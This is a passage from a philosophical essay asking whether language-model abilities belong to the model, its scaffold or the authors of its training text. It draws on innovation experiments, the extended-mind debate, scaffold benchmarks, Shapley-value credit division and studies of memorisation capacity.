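The claim that a model's abilities are recorded human skills is hard to test with familiar tasks, because a model that recommends a hammer for a nail may be repeating what many people have written. In *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) therefore looked for tasks in which common associations would lead to the wrong answer. They distinguish imitation, which passes on existing knowledge and can extend it a little, from innovation, which they think depends on contact with a changing world. They predicted that language models would be good at imitation and worse at innovation.

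Yiu and colleagues tested 42 children aged 3 to 7, 30 adults and five language models. One of their tests was about improvised tools. For instance, a participant had to draw a circle without a compass and could choose a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. People associate the ruler with the compass, but only the teapot has a round edge to trace. In a separate imitation task with the same objects, participants chose the one that went best with the compass, and the right answer was the ruler. Because the order of the options affected the models' answers, the researchers gave each model every problem in all six orders.

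On the imitation task, GPT-4 scored 83.3%, close to the adults' 84.9% and the children's 88.4%. On the innovation task, it scored 75.9%, against 85.2% for the children and 95.7% for the adults. The older model text-davinci-003 scored only 8.9%, far below the 33% expected from random choice, presumably because its associations favored wrong answers.

The other test used a "blicket detector", a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. Sometimes one blicket is enough, and sometimes it takes a combination. Yiu and colleagues used an invented machine with an invented name so that participants could not easily rely on what they had learned from others. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets by trying them. The researchers then described the children's experiments in words to several language models, including ChatGPT, PaLM and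 LaMDA, and the models failed to work out the right kind of rule. In some cases, the models cited the research group's own earlier articles on blicket detectors as the source of their answers.

Yiu and colleagues concluded that machines may need more than large amounts of text and images to innovate as a small child does. Their results fitted that conclusion at the time, although the gap between GPT-4 and the children on the tool task was modest. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) points out that the gap between the children and the adults was larger, and Yiu and colleagues had not concluded from that larger gap that children struggle to innovate.

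Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new tool problems to avoid contamination and added a second misleading object to each. With four options, GPT-4o scored 86.0% when asked to assess each object in turn, which was not significantly different from the 88.2% people scored. The models' explanations also improved. When the task was to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 usually rejected a swimming cap, in one case because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o suggested turning the cap upside down and filling it. Both models did badly on the problem of cutting a cucumber into cubes, for which 80% of people chose a ruler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that knowing this works may take experience of handling such objects.

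Later models have also become better at finding out how an unfamiliar machine works. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, a group that includes Gopnik, renamed the special objects "nexioms" and let both adults and models choose their own tests. There were four objects. Any set of them could be the nexioms, and the machine could need either all of the nexioms or just one, so the number of possible explanations was

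$$2^4 \times 2 = 32.$$

A test that rules out half of the remaining explanations provides one bit of information, and five such tests would reduce 32 explanations to one. When the machine needed all the nexioms, GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, and 34 of 51 adults did so. GPT-5 used an average of 10.4 tests in its successful trials, compared with 11.2 for the successful adults.

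| Task | People | Strongest model in the comparison | A weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvised tools, 3 options (Yiu and colleagues) | Children 85.2%, adults 95.7% | GPT-4: 75.9% | GPT-3.5: 58.9% |
| Improvised tools, 4 options (Gjerde and colleagues) | Adults 88.2% | GPT-4o: 86.0% | GPT-3.5: 52.3% |
| Improvised tools, 9 options (Gjerde and colleagues) | Adults 79.1% | GPT-4o: 71.0% | GPT-3.5: 35.3% |
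| Machine that needs any one nexiom (Samiei and colleagues) | Adults 94% | GPT-5: 100% | DeepSeek-chat: 46% |
| Machine that needs all the nexioms (Samiei and colleagues) | Adults 67% | GPT-5: 92% | DeepSeek-chat: 4% |

Samiei and colleagues selected their "top humans" for having perfect scores, so no model could have beaten them on the harder rule. Their statement that even strong models generally remain below this group is therefore a weaker reason for caution than the design of the 24 trials, which consisted of six arrangements of objects repeated four times each. The five other models also all did worse than the adults on this rule.

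The change in procedure may account for some of the improvement since 2023. In the earlier study, the models had to learn from experiments that children had chosen, which is hard for people too. Under the harder rule, 69% of adults who chose their own tests identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests. But Samiei and colleagues report that models do not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, so it is unclear how much difference the change made.

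Models still struggle with some tests of improvised tool use. In *CreativityBench*, Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026) gave ten models problems that required them to identify an object, the part of it to use, and the physical property that makes it work. Models often chose a plausible object, but performance dropped by more than 60% when they also had to identify the right part and property. Models from the GPT-5 family are better at logical reasoning than Qwen3-32B, a small open model, but did worse at finding new tools. Qian and colleagues took the problems and answers from a database they built with the help of language models, so some answers marked wrong may have been workable. Still, the results are some evidence that models know less about how objects behave than their choice of object suggests.

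The later results undermine the 2023 evidence that language models cannot innovate, but they do not show that the models' abilities came from somewhere other than human text. Many people online explain how to test one thing at a time and what to use when a tool is missing, and GPT-5 could have learned these methods from them. If it did, it learned them well enough to investigate an unfamiliar machine. A student who learns experimental method from a textbook and uses it on a new problem has acquired an ability. If "recorded skill" includes general methods like these, a model's skill can originate in people's writing without being limited to problems that people have already solved.

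Chollet distinguishes tasks that are new to a system from tasks that are new to both the system and its developers, because developers can build their own solutions into a system. We could extend this distinction into a stricter test for language models, using only tasks that are new to everyone who wrote the corpus. Such tasks are hard to find, and a test made of them might be too narrow. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes this criticism of Chollet's own puzzles, saying they may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle rather than general intelligence.

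### Experts who learned from others

It is easy to say whose skill explains a reply from Block's machine, because somebody thought of that reply in advance. This cannot be true of most of what a language model writes. Block cites an estimate that there are about $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. If $10^{15}$ of them make sense and an hour's conversation contains 100, the number of possible conversations is

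$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is more than the number of particles in the universe. Block doesn't mind, because his argument needs the machine only to be logically possible. But no group of authors could have given a real model a reply for every conversation. When a model makes a pun on a prompt that nobody has written before, there may be no Jones who thought of it.

Block also says that his argument does not apply to every machine. If a machine has general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, he thinks its intelligence is its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it. So his example supports crediting the people who wrote the training text only to the extent that a model works like his machine. Claude does not work like his machine when it adds 36 and 59, because it calculates the sum from parts.

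A related reply is that human experts learned from others too. A tax accountant may have learned everything she knows from teachers and textbooks, but when she completes a difficult return correctly, we still credit her with the ability. If learning from other people's writing meant that a model's abilities belonged to those people, the accountant's abilities would seem to belong to her teachers and textbook writers.

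Farrell and colleagues could answer that people, unlike language models, can test what they learn against the world and change it. This difference is important for predicting what someone will discover, but less so for deciding whether she has the skills she already uses. Chollet could add that the accountant learned from far fewer examples than a model does. By his definition, this makes her more intelligent, but it does not make the model less skilled at accounting.

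Philosophers have discussed a similar problem about knowledge that people get from others. On one theory, knowledge differs from a lucky guess because the knower deserves credit for being right. Lackey (2007) argues against this theory in *Why we don't deserve credit for everything we know*. In her example, Morris arrives at a station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The stranger, a lifelong resident of the city, tells him it is two blocks east. Morris now knows where the tower is, but the credit for his being right seems to belong mainly to the stranger.

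John Greco, who defends the credit theory, replies that credit can be shared. A footballer who scores an easy goal after a brilliant pass still deserves credit, even if the player who passed deserves more. Wayne Riggs defends the theory in *Two problems of easy credit* (2009) by distinguishing credit as praise from credit as attributability, meaning whether a success is properly someone's own. Morris deserves little praise for asking a stranger, but his true belief may still be attributable to him.

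This distinction removes much of the conflict over language models. The people who wrote good cover letters may deserve nearly all the praise for a letter that a model writes, and perhaps some payment, but the model may still be able to write such letters. If Lackey is right, someone can know something without deserving any credit for it, and presumably the same could hold for abilities.

The comparison with Morris works best when a model repeats a fact. If Morris can only repeat the directions to the tower, he will be lost going anywhere else because, unlike the stranger, he doesn't know the city. A model that has learned only individual answers is in the same position, but one that can answer new questions of the same kind is more like someone who has learned the way around.

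### Combinations that belong to no contributor

Sometimes no contributor has the whole skill. Khodadad and colleagues' question about formic acid combined facts from two texts, and a model can put those facts together even if neither author knew both. Yiu and colleagues accept that imitation can produce this kind of novelty, and compare it to a Wikipedia entry that several editors write together and none could have written alone. Farrell and colleagues go further and suggest that models could help find patterns "invisible to any particular human".

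Defenders can credit the contributors as a group. This is reasonable for Wikipedia, whose editors read and correct one another's work. But most people whose writing is in a training corpus never worked together, and many could not have known that the others existed. The comparison with markets adds to the difficulty. If a price reflects knowledge that no trader has, we would naturally credit the market with producing that price. By the same reasoning, we should credit a new combination of ideas at least partly to the model that combined them. Shalizi agrees that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things that no individual mind could. He is unsure whether cultural traditions do, and he wrote in 2025 that if large models do, he had no idea what those achievements might be.

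Shalizi also retells a story that shows how a group can have an ability that none of its members has. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, but did not yet have a computer to run it on. They wrote each part of the program on a card and gave the cards to Simon's wife, his three children, aged nine, eleven and thirteen, and some graduate students. Whenever another part of the program called for a card, the person holding it followed its instructions or supplied the information on it. Together they proved theorems, although the children could not have done so alone.

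It is natural to credit Newell and Simon, because they wrote the rules and worked out how to connect them. Nobody did this for a language model. People wrote the text it learned from, its developers designed the training process, and training produced the weights that connect one author's knowledge with another's.

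## The case for crediting the model and its scaffold together

A language model's weights cannot do anything by themselves. For the model to repair a program, other software has to give it the files, pick tokens from its scores, save its edits and run the tests. People who credit the model and its scaffold together argue that the ability belongs to the whole system because the whole system is what acts in the world.

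Coding tests provide some of the best evidence for crediting the model and its scaffold together. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real faults from open-source Python projects, and a system solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) argues that each score on the public leaderboard belongs to a model and the scaffold that runs it, although many people read the leaderboard as a ranking of models. For models entered with several scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 15.6 percentage points. Repeat entries with the same model and scaffold differed by a median of 5.4 points, so chance and unrecorded changes explain only part of the gap. In the most extreme case of repeat entries, three that paired Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a scaffold from the company EPAM solved 198, 277 and 314 faults.

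It is hard to deny that the model and scaffold together have the ability, but it is controversial to claim that the model alone lacks it. Harding and Sharadin would treat most scaffolds as background conditions, like a reader's glasses. Anyone who disagrees needs a reason to count the scaffold as part of what has the ability. The best-known argument of this kind is about people and their notebooks.

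### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, discuss the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Mentally rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second. Choosing and pressing a button that rotates it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, and players often press the button to see whether the shape will fit. If an implant in a player's brain rotated the shape, we would count that as part of her thinking. Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside her head.

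Clark and Chalmers's main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga also hears about the exhibition, and remembers the address. We would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

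Clark and Chalmers don't think that everything a person consults, such as a guidebook she reads once, is part of her mind. They count Otto's notebook because he nearly always has it, finds things in it easily and trusts it without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it, although they are less sure that this matters.

By these standards, some parts of a scaffold have a better claim than others. A model's weights normally stay the same while it works, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so scaffolds for long tasks often include a file of notes that the model writes and rereads. That file is much like Otto's notebook. The search service that helped GPT-5.5 with catalysts is more like the guidebook, because a careful research agent should doubt some of what a search returns.

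One objection is that a thinker's real abilities are the ones she takes everywhere, whereas a scaffold can be removed. Clark and Chalmers reply that an aid only has to be reliably there when needed, since brains are interrupted too, for example by sleep. This reply works well for a product whose scaffold never changes, and Harding and Sharadin's rule about fixed features gives a similar result. The reply works much less well for a model whose weights are public, because anyone can put the model in a different scaffold.

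In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa argue that being coupled to a thinker doesn't make something part of the thinker. They open with a joke about a pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4 because it was coupled to a mathematician. In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, they give the example of the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms and so controls the air conditioner. The bending happens only in the strip, even though the strip and the room constantly affect each other.

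Clark and Chalmers could say that Otto and his notebook form one system, and that the system does the thinking. Adams and Aizawa are willing to grant that the system exists, but point out that not every part of a system has to do what the whole system does. In an air-conditioning system, for example, the coils cool the air but the thermostat does not.

Clark replied to Adams and Aizawa in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, and Piredda (2017) also defends the extended mind in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*. Supporters of the extended mind can at least point out that no single neuron thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 either. Adams and Aizawa want a test for which processes count as thinking, and suggest that thinking requires representations whose meaning does not come from convention. This test is not much help in separating a model from its scaffold because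 it may well exclude both, since Adams and Aizawa list digital computers among the devices that process information without thinking.

Which side is right about minds matters less when deciding what has an ability. Adams and Aizawa agree that a brain and its tools are jointly responsible for a finished journal article, and an air-conditioning system can cool a room. A model and its scaffold can therefore have an ability as a whole, whether or not the scaffold does any thinking. But this doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, since one part may account for nearly all of the performance. Researchers have to change the model and the scaffold separately to find out how much each contributes.

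### The same models in different scaffolds

In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Starace used 53 questions from the easiest level and 86 from the next, and planned three attempts at each question for every pairing of model and scaffold. Of the 6,255 planned attempts, 5,907 finished without a technical error. The models' extended reasoning modes were off throughout.

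In the simplest scaffold, ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools until it gives an answer. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model takes three roles: it plans the work, carries it out, and checks the answer, sending it back if something is wrong. In planner-then-executor, the model writes a full plan without using tools, then receives the plan in a fresh prompt and follows it.

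The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the harder level. It leaves out attempts affected by a fault in the software that connected Anthropic's models to a web tool.

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56% | 84% | 82% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 51% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69% | 75% | 86% |
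| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 78% | 82% |

A different model comes first in each column, although some of the leads are small enough to be due to chance. Changing the scaffold affects Opus the most, with 28 points between its best and worst scores.

If we count the attempts affected by the fault as failures, Opus's best score falls from 84% to 70%, and the gap becomes 14 points. ReAct also had a web browser instead of the other two scaffolds' search tool, and no text editor, so the gap reflects its tools as well as how it organised the work. The other two scaffolds had the same tools, so they are easier to compare. Moving from Planner-Actor-Rater to planner-then-executor raised Gemini's score by 11 points and lowered Haiku's by 26 (before rounding), so which scaffold did better depended on the model.

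Before running the experiment, Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds. On the easier questions this was true of the Claude models, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28, so scaffolds may not matter less as models improve.

Starace concludes that scores from a single scaffold are "scaffold-conditional point estimates, not model properties". The results clearly support calling the scores scaffold-conditional, but the claim that they are not model properties is more debatable. Harding and Sharadin would judge Opus under its best conditions, so they would treat the 84% as the better estimate of its ability and the 56% as the result of poor conditions. They could add that Opus filled all three roles in Planner-Actor-Rater. The scaffold controlled when Opus was called and what input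 it received, but Opus did the planning, the work and the checking, aside from what the tools contributed.

### When a stronger model writes the scaffold

Crediting the model is harder when the scaffold contains someone else's reasoning. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini, without changing its weights. The tasks came from four sets of questions about what people believe, want or intend. Many of the questions depend on whether a character saw something change.

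Qian and colleagues call the model that writes the scaffold the builder. Each builder received the instructions, a sample program for calling GPT-5.4-mini, and 195 questions with answers. It could write any prompts, rules or code and test them on those questions. On average, it ran about five tests. The researchers then ran each finished scaffold on a hidden test of 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 out of 1 without a scaffold. With scaffolds, it averaged 0.763 over 57 runs, and every run beat the original score. The best run, which used a scaffold written by GPT-5.5, scored 0.912. Even the larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold.

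| Author of the scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini | Average score |
|---|---|
| No scaffold | 0.488 |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 0.681 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, lowest reasoning effort | 0.711 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 0.856 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.875 |
| Human researchers | 0.939 |

Much of the gain came from taking work away from GPT-5.4-mini. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without its help. In a run with a scaffold written by Opus 4.7, code and rules answered essentially all of them, and the system scored 0.879. Replacing GPT-5.4-mini with another model would have made almost no difference to that system, so it would be wrong to say GPT-5.4-mini can answer 88% of these questions.

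GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 worked out how to answer the questions, but they were not running during the test. Clark and Chalmers distinguish what drives a person's thinking now from what shaped it in the past. They allow that one person could be part of another's mind, as when one member of an unusually close couple relies on the other the way Otto relies on his notebook. A model that has finished building a system does not meet this standard, though the code it wrote may. It is therefore most accurate to credit the finished system, and mainly its code, with the ability to answer the questions, and GPT-5.5 with the different ability to write such code.

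GPT-5.5 wrote rules that worked on questions it had not seen, whereas the programmers of Block's machine wrote out every reply. GPT-5.5's scaffolds scored 100% on the set with the most regular questions, but the eight strongest scaffolds averaged 70% on questions about what one character thinks another thinks a third thinks, and so on to four levels. The rules are still narrow, and nobody should expect them to make sense of a quarrel between neighbours. In Chollet's terms, the builder bought the system some skill at four kinds of question.

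Qian and colleagues suggest that scaffolds mainly recover abilities that a model already has but does not use reliably. As evidence, they report that GPT-5.4-mini, the weaker of two models, gained more from the same five builders. Its score rose by 0.262, while that of Gemini-3.5-flash, which began at 0.761, rose by 0.110. But when a scaffold's code answers a question without calling the model, the answer is the same for both models, so the one with the lower starting score automatically gains more. Their explanation is more plausible for the parts of a scaffold that clean up the format of the model's answers or give it clearer prompts.

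The scaffolds that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself are better evidence for crediting the model. They raised its average score from 0.488 to 0.681 without help from a stronger model. It had labelled examples and a coding tool, but the reasoning in the scaffolds was its own.

In Starace's experiment, the strongest Claude model gained the most on the harder questions, whereas in Qian and colleagues' study the weaker model did, probably because the scaffolds had different roles. Starace's scaffolds called the same model at every stage, so a better model could contribute more each time. The best scaffolds in Qian and colleagues' study replaced the model on most questions, so the choice of model mattered less.

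### Dividing the credit

When the model and scaffold both contribute, it is natural to ask how much of the success belongs to each. Suppose that a weak and a strong model take the same test with and without a scaffold, and get these scores out of 100:

| | No scaffold | With scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 | 30 |
| Strong model | 40 | 80 |

The scaffold adds 10 points to the weak model's score and 40 to the strong model's. Replacing the weak model with the strong one adds 20 points without the scaffold and 50 with it. Making both changes adds 60 points. The gains from making each change alone total 30, so the other 30 points appear only when the strong model and the scaffold are used together.

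Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, first published in 1974, argues that there is no natural way to divide an effect like this. Lewontin, a geneticist, was writing about attempts to say how much of a human trait is due to genes and how much to environment. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. But if one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks, because neither man's work is useful without the other's. Similarly, we cannot say how many inches of a man's height come from his genes. The extra 30 points in the example are like the second wall, since they depend on the model and the scaffold working together.

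We can still adopt a rule for sharing them. The most popular is the Shapley value, from the mathematical theory of cooperative games. We imagine adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and average what each part adds. If the scaffold comes first, it adds 10 points and the strong model then adds 50. If the strong model comes first, it adds 20 and the scaffold then adds 40. The averages are

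$$\text{scaffold}=\frac{10+40}{2}=25,\qquad \text{model}=\frac{20+50}{2}=35.$$

For a set $N$ of $n$ parts, let $f(Z)$ be the score when only the parts in $Z$ are present. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{Z\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|Z|!\,(n-|Z|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(Z\cup\{i\})-f(Z)\bigr].$$

The square brackets contain what part $i$ adds to the parts already there, and the fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly those parts come before it. The shares always add up to the total gain (here, 25 + 35 = 60), a property that *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) lists as efficiency. The method also treats the parts equally, since neither gets an advantage from always coming first.

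The equal treatment is a choice, however. Each part gets the points it adds on its own plus half of the 30 that they add only together, and nothing about the model or the scaffold makes half the right amount. The calculation also requires a starting point. In the example this was the weak model without a scaffold, but we could compare the same finished system with something else:

| What the strong model replaces | Its scores without and with the scaffold | Credit to the scaffold | Credit to the strong model |
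|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 20 and 30 | 25 | 35 |
| No model at all | 0 and 0 | 20 | 60 |
| A model almost as good | 38 and 76 | 39 | 3 |

In every row, the strong model scores 40 alone and 80 with the scaffold, but its credit ranges from 3 to 60 points depending only on the comparison. Each row can be right for some purpose. For example, a company deciding whether to pay for an upgrade from a model that is almost as good should look at the last row.

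A Shapley value can also conceal how a part contributes. *CO-GRAFT* (2026) examines search agents that divide their work into four roles, including reasoning. It replaces the original model with a version trained by reinforcement learning in every combination of roles. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, replacing the model only in the reasoning role raised the score by 18.8 points, and that role's Shapley value was 20.6. With Llama-3.2-3B, the same change added only 0.1 points, but the Shapley value was 10.3. Nearly all of that value came from combinations in which the trained version also handled other roles. Someone who saw only the Shapley value might upgrade the reasoning alone and gain almost nothing.

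Another problem is that a part can earn a large share just by being necessary. Suppose a model's answers score 80 when a small program extracts them from its output, and 0 without it. The model and the program would each get 40 points, even though the program might be three lines long and easy to replace. *SkillShapley* (2026), which values the separate steps in written instructions for agents, gives a similar warning about workflows in which removing one step makes every later step fail.

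Shares of credit calculated for one model may not apply to another. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) calculates exact Shapley values for five components of a scaffold by testing all 32 combinations. The components' interference with one another reversed between a model with 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

Shapley values are useful when people want a consistent rule for dividing something, such as a payment or a limited budget for improvements. They do not measure how much of the ability was already in the model. The four scores in the first table are more informative than the two shares because they show what happens when either part changes.

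### Shares of a leaderboard

Researchers often ask how much of the variation among systems comes from their models and how much from their scaffolds. In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) estimates this for 166 entries on SWE-bench Verified, using a method from educational testing that estimates each system's ability and each task's difficulty. Across all entries, models account for 53% of the variance in ability, scaffolds for 38%, and particular pairings of the two for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appear in only one scaffold, so it is often impossible to tell whether a strong result comes from the model or the scaffold. Among the 35 entries where models and scaffolds overlap enough to separate them, the shares are 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done through a computer's command line, they are 88%, 8% and 4%.

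These figures appear to strongly support crediting the model, and they suggest that someone choosing among the systems on these leaderboards should usually consider the model first. Because the share for pairs is small, adding a typical model effect to a typical scaffold effect predicts most scores fairly well. The estimates for SWE-bench are rough, with a plausible range of 2% to 39% for scaffolds, and Bulut warns that they are not causal, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together.

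Another reason for caution, from Lewontin's essay, is that shares of variance describe differences within a particular group and change when the group changes. If a leaderboard listed only the four systems in the example, the model would account for 59% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 30% and the combination for 11%. If we replaced the weak model with the one that scores 38 and 76, the scaffold's share would rise above 99%, even though the scaffold would still have the same effect on the strong model's score.

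If every entry used the same excellent scaffold, the scaffold would account for none of the variance in scores because it didn't vary, even though removing it might ruin every score. A small share of the variance also doesn't limit what a new scaffold could do. Lewontin makes this point about heritability, the share of a trait's variation that genetic differences account for. Even if a trait's heritability is 100%, a simple change in the environment could alter the trait completely.

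How important scaffolds look also depends on how researchers summarise the variation. *Coding Agents Have Converged* uses a similar overlapping part of the SWE-bench leaderboard but reports the range of effects instead of shares of variance. The best and worst scaffolds differ by an estimated 37.6 points and the best and worst models by 47.9, so scaffolds look almost as important as models. Averages can hide large effects. In *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which tested how scaffolds affect measures of safety, the average effect was very small, but for one model on one test it reached 47.5 points.

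Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, agrees that it makes no sense to divide the credit for a single case between entangled causes, but thinks one cause may still be responsible for more of the variation in a population. He argues that analysis of variance is a poor way to measure this. A more direct approach is often available for language models. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends testing models in several scaffolds to compare the models, and treating the scaffold as part of what is being measured when evaluating a finished system.

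The same reasoning applies to training data. A model's skill in chemistry depends on both the corpus and the process that learns from it, so there is no natural percentage of that skill to credit to the chemists who wrote the texts. Credit to individual texts also depends on what else is in the corpus. If two textbooks explain the same method, removing either one may make no difference, while removing both might leave the model unable to use the method. Shapley averaging would split the credit equally between them, but to find out whether the model would lose the skill, someone has to specify which texts to remove and train a model without them.

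## How much of a model's performance is memorised

A single text, such as a test question printed with its answer, is the smallest piece of training data whose removal can affect a test score. If a model would have answered the question just as well without that text, its success did not depend on memorising it. Researchers define "memorised" differently, however, and they can rarely afford to train a large model again without the text to check.

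### Reciting a text and depending on it

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) studies verbatim extraction, in which a model completes a passage from its training data word for word. Suppose the data contains the sentence "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of "My phone number is".

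Carlini and colleagues gave models from the GPT-Neo family the beginnings of passages from their training data and checked whether they produced the next 50 tokens exactly. They estimated that the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. Larger models reproduced more, and passages repeated many times in the data were much easier to extract. Longer prompts also led the models to reproduce more. In a sample that over-represented repeated passages, the largest model correctly completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450.

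Some passages are so predictable that a model can complete them without having seen them. To allow for this, "Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models" gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different dataset. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences and common phrases, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. Extraction tests can therefore count easy guesses as memorised text. They can also miss memorisation, because a model may get a question right thanks to having seen it and still be unable to recite it.

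Counterfactual memorisation avoids both problems. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define it as the expected score on an item when it was in the training set minus the expected score when it was not. If $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on the dataset $S$, and $M(A(S),x)$ is that model's score on item $x$, then

$$\operatorname{mem}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{S\ni x}\bigl[M(A(S),x)\bigr]-\mathbb{E}_{S\not\ni x}\bigl[M(A(S),x)\bigr].$$

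The averages cover many random training sets and training runs, because two runs can differ by chance. If models trained on a question get it right 90% of the time, and models not trained on it get it right 60% of the time, the question's counterfactual memorisation is 0.3.

To estimate this for real text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For each document, they compared the share of tokens predicted correctly by the roughly 100 models that had seen it with the share predicted correctly by the roughly 300 that had not. An announcement written entirely in capital letters had a counterfactual memorisation of 0.65. A routine report about new stock options had only 0.04, because the same website had published almost identical reports about other companies, so models that had not seen this one had seen others like it.

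The stock report also shows a limitation of leaving out a single text. As with the two textbooks that explain the same method, the omission may change little while a similar text remains. To decide whether to credit a model with an ability, we therefore need to compare training with a text to training without it or any near copy. Verbatim extraction matters more for privacy and copyright, where reciting the text may itself do the harm.

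### What can fit in the weights

Block's machine has a stored reply for every conversation. Measurements of how much a network can store show that a language model is not a compressed version of this machine, because its weights cannot hold the whole training corpus.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small networks on random sequences of tokens. Such sequences contain no patterns to learn, so a network can predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. It takes 11 bits to pick one of 2,048 tokens, so each sequence contained 704 bits of information. The researchers then calculated how much shorter a description of the data $x$ could be for someone who had the trained network $\hat\theta$:

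$$\text{bits memorised}=H(x)-H(x\mid\hat\theta).$$

Here $H(x)$ is the length of the shortest description of $x$ without the network, and $H(x\mid\hat\theta)$ is the length with it. As the training data grew, the number of bits memorised rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 sequences. Across networks of different sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter.

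Morris and colleagues mention a recent model with 8 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its capacity would be

$$8\times10^{9}\times3.6\approx2.9\times10^{10}\text{ bits}\approx3.6\text{ gigabytes}.$$

They put its training data at around 7 terabytes, or about 3.7 bits per token. This is a compressed size. In the data that Carlini and colleagues used, 50 tokens averaged 127 characters, which would take about 20 bits per token as plain text. Even compressed, the corpus is about 1,900 times larger than what the model could store.

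The networks that Morris and colleagues measured in this way had at most 20 million parameters, so applying their estimate to a model with 8 billion is a long extrapolation. Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites earlier work that found about 2 bits per parameter for invented facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.8 bits in an experiment with random labels. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. The model takes up around 32 gigabytes on disk, and even if every bit stored text, it would hold less than 0.5% of the compressed corpus.

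This argument rules out a complete lookup table, but the model could still have memorised a great deal. If it used its whole capacity to store text at 3.7 bits per token, it could hold about 7.7 billion tokens, or more than 50,000 books of 100,000 words each. Most benchmarks have only a few hundred or a few thousand questions, so a model could memorise all of them using very little of its capacity.

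Whether a model memorises a text depends heavily on how often the text is repeated in its training data. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models, each pair on the same English corpus, but inserted extra material such as book passages, biographies and test questions into the data for one model of each pair. They chose at random how many copies of each item to insert, up to 256. Together, the copies made up only 0.016% of the larger corpus they used, which had 500 billion tokens. The models memorised an inserted text better when the rest of the corpus was smaller, so memorisation depends on how often a text occurs relative to the rest of the data.

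Morris and colleagues trained networks on web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates, so that each passage occurred only once. The larger the dataset, the less of it the networks could recite. With a large enough dataset, they completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen, so any successful completion came from prediction rather than memory.

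If large models generalise because they run out of room to memorise, giving a model more room might make it generalise less, and there is some evidence of this. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) added sentences about invented creatures with invented properties to the training data of models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The creatures fell into categories that were never named but could be inferred from their shared properties. The researchers then taught the models a new property of one creature and checked whether they predicted it for another in the same category. Larger models tended to do this less. In the model family with the most sizes, larger models also learned the individual facts faster. However, there were only eight creatures, and a general rule about so few is of little use to a large model.

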